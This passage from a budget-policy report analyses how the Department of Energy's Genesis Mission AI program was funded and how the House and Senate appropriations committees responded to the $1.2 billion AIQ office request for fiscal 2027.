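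Six offices issued the call together, probably because the program had no account of its own. The FY2026 law, enacted eight weeks earlier, included no such account, so the offices most likely had to use money that Congress had given them for their existing work. A $2 million award from the cleanup office would be new money for the winning team, but it would not increase DOE's research budget.

The largest figure came in the summer, when Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the DOE-led effort, according to E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*. The same report said that 278 projects had won funding out of more than 5,000 applications, or less than 6 percent. The $5 billion is more than five times the total DOE counted as AI in FY2026, so much of it must come from other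 agencies, later years, or programs that DOE does not count as AI. Agencies can also "commit" money they already have, so the announcement does not show that Congress provided $5 billion for the Genesis Mission.

DOE announced another $159 million in awards in October 2026. The deadline for committing the Section 50404 money had passed on 30 September, so that money could have funded these awards only if DOE had committed it by then.

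| Announcement | Amount | Likely source | New AI money from Congress |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| First awards, December 2025 | over $320 million | Reconciliation law and other DOE appropriations | up to $150 million |
| Call for proposals, March 2026 | $293 million | Budgets of six DOE offices | none identified |
| Commitments, summer 2026 | over $5 billion | Several federal agencies | unclear |
| Awards, October 2026 | $159 million | Probably existing DOE budgets | none identified |

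The three DOE amounts add up to at least $772 million, but that is not a reliable total for the program because it may count some money twice. The $293 million in the March call for proposals was money DOE planned to award later, so it may include some of the summer or October awards. The $5 billion may also include all of the DOE amounts. Adding the $772 million to DOE's FY2026 AI crosscut of $888.9 million could also count money twice, because the crosscut may already include awards from programs' regular budgets. Only the $150 million from Section 50404 was clearly new money for AI.

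### The dispute over redirected research money

The main objection to how the administration has funded the Genesis Mission is that, if most of the money is not new, it has to come from something else. E&E News described the $5 billion announcement as one of the clearest signs of an effort to reshape federal science spending. It said the administration is steering money toward AI projects and individual researchers, and away from the universities and other institutions that have traditionally dominated federally funded research.

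The administration's budget requests support the objection. For FY2026, it proposed ending DOE's research on atmospheric and environmental systems and its Earth system modeling, while adding AI to the remaining biology research. According to the American Institute of Physics, the FY2027 request would cut Earth system modeling by 76 percent and focus the remaining work on "harnessing AI" and the Genesis Mission.

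DOE justifies these choices by arguing that AI will make research more productive. When it announced the December awards, it said the new platform was designed to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. It had defended the FY2026 cuts in similar terms, writing that the laboratories were "capable of doing more with less".

This is a reasonable argument for investing in AI, but a weaker one for these cuts. The doubling is a goal for the 2030s, while a closed program loses its staff and data within a year or two. AI models also depend on measurements, and a better model can't recover observations that nobody made. Both requests would close the Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility, which observes clouds and the atmosphere.

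Congress rejected the administration's proposed cut to the Office of Science for FY2026. The office's total resources grew by $160 million and the amount counted as AI grew by $98.8 million, which left about $61 million more for everything else. That 0.8 percent increase was probably a small cut after inflation. The totals therefore do not show AI displacing other science on a large scale that year. There could still have been a good deal of redirection within individual programs, because the crosscut counts a biologist who gave up a project to work on AI the same way as one who added an AI tool to her existing project.

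## The fiscal 2027 request for $1.2 billion and Congress's response

The administration sent Congress its FY2027 request on 3 April 2026, ten weeks after the President signed the FY2026 law. The request included $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum (AIQ), which would manage the Genesis Mission. DOE had previously requested only $5 million for an AI office, the coordinating office it set up in 2019. The AIQ request was larger than the $1,104.4 million requested for the whole of ASCR.

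### What the $1.2 billion was for

The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* makes the case for the request in a few pages. Artificial Intelligence and Quantum (AIQ) would support "multiple AI supercomputers" at Argonne and Oak Ridge, pay for equipment and infrastructure, and arrange partnerships with companies to provide more computing. With the Office of Science, it would also "explore incentive-based competitions" for quantum computers that scientists could use.

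DOE listed the $1.2 billion in a single row of the budget table and did not divide it among these purposes. It did not give the number of machines, prices, staffing levels or estimates for later years, and it referred readers to two web announcements for information about the computers. A table of spending by location assigns all the money to "Washington Headquarters", although the computers would be in Illinois and Tennessee. By contrast, DOE splits ASCR's smaller budget into separate lines for research and computing facilities, and explains the changes.

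DOE also did not make clear whether it mainly wanted to buy computers or to run them. One passage lists "the acquisition of supercomputers" first among the uses of the money. Another says the money would cover "facility operations of new supercomputers" and infrastructure improvements. A purchase is mostly a one-time cost, but a laboratory pays for electricity, cooling and staff as long as a machine runs. If much of the $1.2 billion was for operations, Congress would have faced similar costs in FY2028 and beyond, which DOE did not estimate.

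The lack of detail may be because AIQ was only a few months old and DOE was probably still working out terms with its industry partners. But it would also have left appropriators with little control. Under the House's FY2027 bill, DOE needs approval to move more than a small amount between the programs in the committee's table. With only one line for AIQ, that limit would not apply within the office, so DOE could in principle have shifted hundreds of millions of dollars from supercomputers to quantum competitions without approval.

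### Old money and the science total

The administration proposed to pay for AIQ with unspent IIJA money for hydrogen hubs, which are regional networks of hydrogen producers and users. The Congressional Research Service describes a second transfer, of $3.5 billion, for "baseload" power, which comes from plants that can run around the clock. The administration also asked Congress to cancel another $15.2 billion of IIJA funding. AIQ would have received about 6 percent of the nearly $20 billion the administration wanted to take from the 2021 law.

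A transfer appeals to appropriators because it does not use their limited new money. The House committee had $58.5 billion for its whole Energy and Water bill, $461 million more than in FY2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* (2026). Paying for AIQ with new money would have taken more than twice that increase. But Congress can spend the hydrogen money only once, so it would need another source of funding for recurring costs such as the supercomputers' electricity.

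The administration proposed less money for science unless AIQ is counted as a science program. The Office of Science's budget would have fallen by $1.111 billion, or 13 percent, to $7.139 billion. ASCR would have lost only 1 percent, while biology and environmental research would have dropped from $854 million to $396 million, about two fifths of the total cut. The House Science Committee's June hearing paper reports a $116 million increase for science programs because it includes AIQ among them.

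The paper's figure is roughly right by its own way of counting. Adding $1.2 billion to $7.139 billion gives $8.339 billion, which is $89 million above the FY2026 appropriation. The remaining $27 million difference may come from leaving out the Office of Science's staff costs. But the existing programs as a group would have lost $1.1 billion, while a new office with a different purpose would have gained slightly more.

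### AI spending outside the new office

AIQ, the proposed new AI office, accounts for all of the growth in DOE's AI crosscut. The FY2027 total of $1,969.0 million is more than double the $888.9 million for FY2026. Without AIQ, the total is $769.0 million, a decrease of 13 percent. DOE's existing offices would therefore have received less for AI overall, although several of them would have received more.

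The changes were uneven and often had little to do with changes in the rest of an office's budget. The table compares the Department of Energy's AI figures, in millions of dollars, with the Congressional Research Service's totals for the same offices and accounts.

| | AI, FY2026 | AI, FY2027 request | Change in AI | Change in whole budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Office of Science | 372.7 | 370.4 | −1% | −13% |
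| NNSA Weapons Activities | 219.8 | 161.6 | −26% | +35% |
| Critical minerals and energy innovation | 97.9 | 29.2 | −70% | −40% |
| Oil, gas, coal and geothermal | 30.2 | 50.9 | +68% | +4% |

DOE protected AI from the cuts it proposed for the Office of Science, where all other funding would have fallen by about 14 percent. Within ASCR, AI funding would have grown by $2.5 million, and DOE planned to put more money into partnerships with industry on new AI hardware and to begin funding robotics for automated laboratories. AI funding in most of the other science programs would have fallen by a few percent or less.

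DOE listed $224.7 million for AI across NNSA, $57.9 million less than in FY2026. Nearly all of the decrease was in the weapons account, even though the administration wanted to raise that account by $7.1 billion, mostly for purposes other than AI. One possible reason for the decrease is that NNSA still had some of its $115 million in reconciliation money, which the crosscut leaves out. Funding for AI in nonproliferation would have risen slightly, to $52.4 million.

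For the applied offices, the request mostly followed the administration's energy policy. It would have cut funding for AI work on solar and wind from $16.0 million in FY2026 to zero, and for AI research on vehicles and transportation from $46.9 million to $2.4 million. The oil and gas program's AI funding would have more than tripled to $24.0 million, for work that includes predicting how steel deforms at high temperatures. The nuclear office would have lost AI money overall but gained $12.1 million for advanced reactors. One project there uses AI to give companies access to engineering records from the Fast Flux Test Facility, an old DOE test reactor.

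Some of the links to the Genesis Mission are weak. The Office of Electricity describes two of its AI entries, worth $950,000 and $615,000, only as supporting the mission. The Office of Science describes its research in every program as coordinated under Genesis. That description is so broad that almost any science funding could count as support for the mission, which affects how to interpret both committees' responses.

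### The House committee's answer

House Republicans released their Energy and Water bill on 14 May. Picon (2026) wrote in the E&E News article *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill* that it would produce a department "more focused on nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence and computing than ever before". The full Appropriations Committee approved the bill on 20 May by 34 votes to 25.

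The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill on 20 May, according to its announcement and its official record, *Full Committee Votes* (2026). The Congressional Research Service gives the date as 22 April, which must be a mistake, because the committee had not yet released the bill in April.

The bill contains no money for AIQ. The committee did not include either of the proposed IIJA transfers, although it used other money from the same law for nuclear power. It also turned down a proposed Office of Fusion, which would have helped companies commercialize fusion energy. In billions of dollars, its main decisions were:

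| | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | House committee |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIQ | – | 1.200 | – |
| Office of Science | 8.250 | 7.139 | 8.525 |
| of which ASCR | 1.116 | 1.104 | about 1.18 |
| of which biology and environment | 0.854 | 0.396 | 0.800 |
| ARPA-E | 0.350 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| NNSA | 25.404 | 32.802 | 27.072 |

The committee offered $186 million more for the Office of Science alone than the administration had requested for the Office of Science and AIQ together. ASCR would gain about $64 million over FY2026, roughly a twentieth of what AIQ would have received, and the committee would reverse most of the proposed cut to biology and environmental research. NNSA would get an increase of 7 percent instead of 29 percent.

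The committee supported the Genesis Mission even though it refused to fund the office. It lists "furthering" the President's executive order on the mission among the bill's achievements, and calls the mission a "coordinated national effort" to speed up discovery with AI. In H.Rept. 119-667, the committee also asks DOE for details of the mission's costs, a reasonable demand given how little the AIQ justification contained. Under the bill, Genesis would continue to draw on ASCR and other existing programs, which would have somewhat more money to share with it.

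Representative Andrew Clyde, a Georgia Republican, proposed an amendment to cut the Office of Science to the President's requested level. Chuck Fleischmann of Tennessee, the Republican who chairs the energy and water subcommittee, strongly opposed it, and the committee rejected it by voice vote, according to the American Public Power Association. The association puts the proposed cut at $1.86 billion, but the bill exceeds the request by $1.386 billion, so the association's figure is probably missing a digit.

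Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment on funding for DOE programs, which failed 25 to 31. The committee's Republicans said the Democratic amendments they rejected would have added spending without offsets and created more bureaucracy.

H.R. 9022 then stalled before reaching a vote of the full House. On 23 June the Rules Committee approved terms for debating it. The proposals it did not clear for debate included one by Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, for a report on "Shadow AI", meaning unauthorized AI in DOE's computer systems. Two days later, *GOP chaos thwarts spending bills, housing package* (Picon, 2026) reported that a revolt by the President and some conservatives had upset Congress's agenda. The House set the debate terms aside on 13 July, and the U.S. House of Representatives' page for the bill lists no later floor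 action. The bill's figures therefore represent only a committee's position.

### The Senate committee's draft

The Senate took much longer to produce a bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its Energy and Water bill on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, along with an explanatory statement and four other spending bills. The committee's announcement mentions no vote, so the draft carries less weight than a bill the Senate has passed.

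The Senate draft also leaves out AIQ. Its explanatory statement recommends a total ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work in three DOE offices, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026), an article on the government technology site FedScoop. The House committee and the Senate draft left out the $1.2 billion request, which Wilkinson describes as a rejection by both chambers.

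The Senate's $467.8 million is 39 percent of the AIQ request, but it only limits what three offices may spend on Genesis out of their regular budgets, whereas AIQ would have had its own funding.

The ceiling still gives DOE written permission to spend a substantial amount on the mission, which would make that spending harder to challenge later as a misuse of program funds. It also protects other research from unlimited demands, though how much depends on what counts as Genesis work. The Office of Science's AI entries alone came to $372.7 million in FY2026, which is most of the limit for three offices. If the ceiling covered everything that DOE describes as coordinated under Genesis, the department would have to cut back. If it covered only new projects carrying the Genesis name, DOE could increase its AI spending substantially without reaching the limit.

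The two committees disagreed sharply on other science funding. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reported that the Senate drafts included modest increases for the National Science Foundation and NASA's science programs, while House appropriators wanted cuts of 20 and 17 percent. Their agreement about AIQ despite these differences suggests that the office is unlikely to receive its $1.2 billion in a final bill, though negotiators can add provisions that neither side first proposed.

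### Gil's case for more money

Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science and director of the Genesis Mission, spent much of 2026 trying to persuade Congress to fund the program. He told Wilkinson in November that it was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". He said he had been working with members of both parties in both chambers, and giving demonstrations and technical help to the relevant committees.

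Gil argues that the program is already working well with the money it has but needs more to achieve results on the scale the economy warrants. He describes Genesis as a "decade-long endeavor" that cannot succeed at that scale unless Congress adopts it as its own. He also points to work that remains, especially preparing the laboratories' existing datasets for AI.

The Genesis Mission has considerable outside support. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, though much of it may not be new money, and industry partners have pledged $2.5 billion in total. The Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies and other organizations take part, grew from about 40 members in July to around 70 in November. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) also says the mission has "secured billions in public-private partnerships".

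The industry pledges are not equivalent to $2.5 billion in appropriations. Companies are offering computing time, access to their models, and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge. These could be very valuable to a research team, but a laboratory can't use them to pay scientists' salaries or electricity bills, and their stated value depends on the prices the companies set. A company may also gain from its pledge, because researchers who build their work around its models may become paying customers.

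The pledges could even weaken Gil's case, because an appropriator might conclude that a program with $7.5 billion in commitments does not urgently need another $1.2 billion. Gil replies that partners can contribute but that "there's no doubt we're limited". That is plausible for the work partners are least likely to fund, such as cleaning old data and running government computers. DOE's argument would have been more convincing if it had shown how much of the AIQ request was for such work.

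Gil has also disputed reports that his office was diverting funds from other research to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). A separate appropriation would probably be his best defense, because with $1.2 billion of its own, the mission would have less reason to draw on the budgets of physics or biology programs. The committees have made competition for those funds more likely by supporting Genesis but refusing to fund AIQ. But the administration proposed AIQ in the same budget that would have cut the Office of Science by 13 percent, so researchers had reason to doubt that funding the new office would spare their own programs.

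### The stopgap to 11 December

DOE and its laboratories are operating at FY2026 funding levels under a continuing resolution that expires at midnight on 11 December 2026. As of 23 November, Congress had not passed a full-year bill, and Wilkinson reported that lawmakers would have less than two weeks to agree on one after returning the following week.

The stopgap provides no money for AIQ because the office had no FY2026 appropriation to continue. ASCR can keep spending at a rate of about $1.116 billion a year, without the increase in the House bill. Genesis can use money from existing programs, as it did in its first year.

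To reach an agreement, negotiators will have to decide whether to keep the Senate's ceiling. The House committee's larger budget for ASCR may matter more to AI research than any budget line named for Genesis. Another short stopgap would postpone those choices. A full-year stopgap, as in FY2025, could leave the Senate's ceiling without effect, since it appears only in the statement accompanying a draft bill. DOE would then have no new money for AIQ, but more freedom to decide how much of its existing research budget to spend on Genesis.
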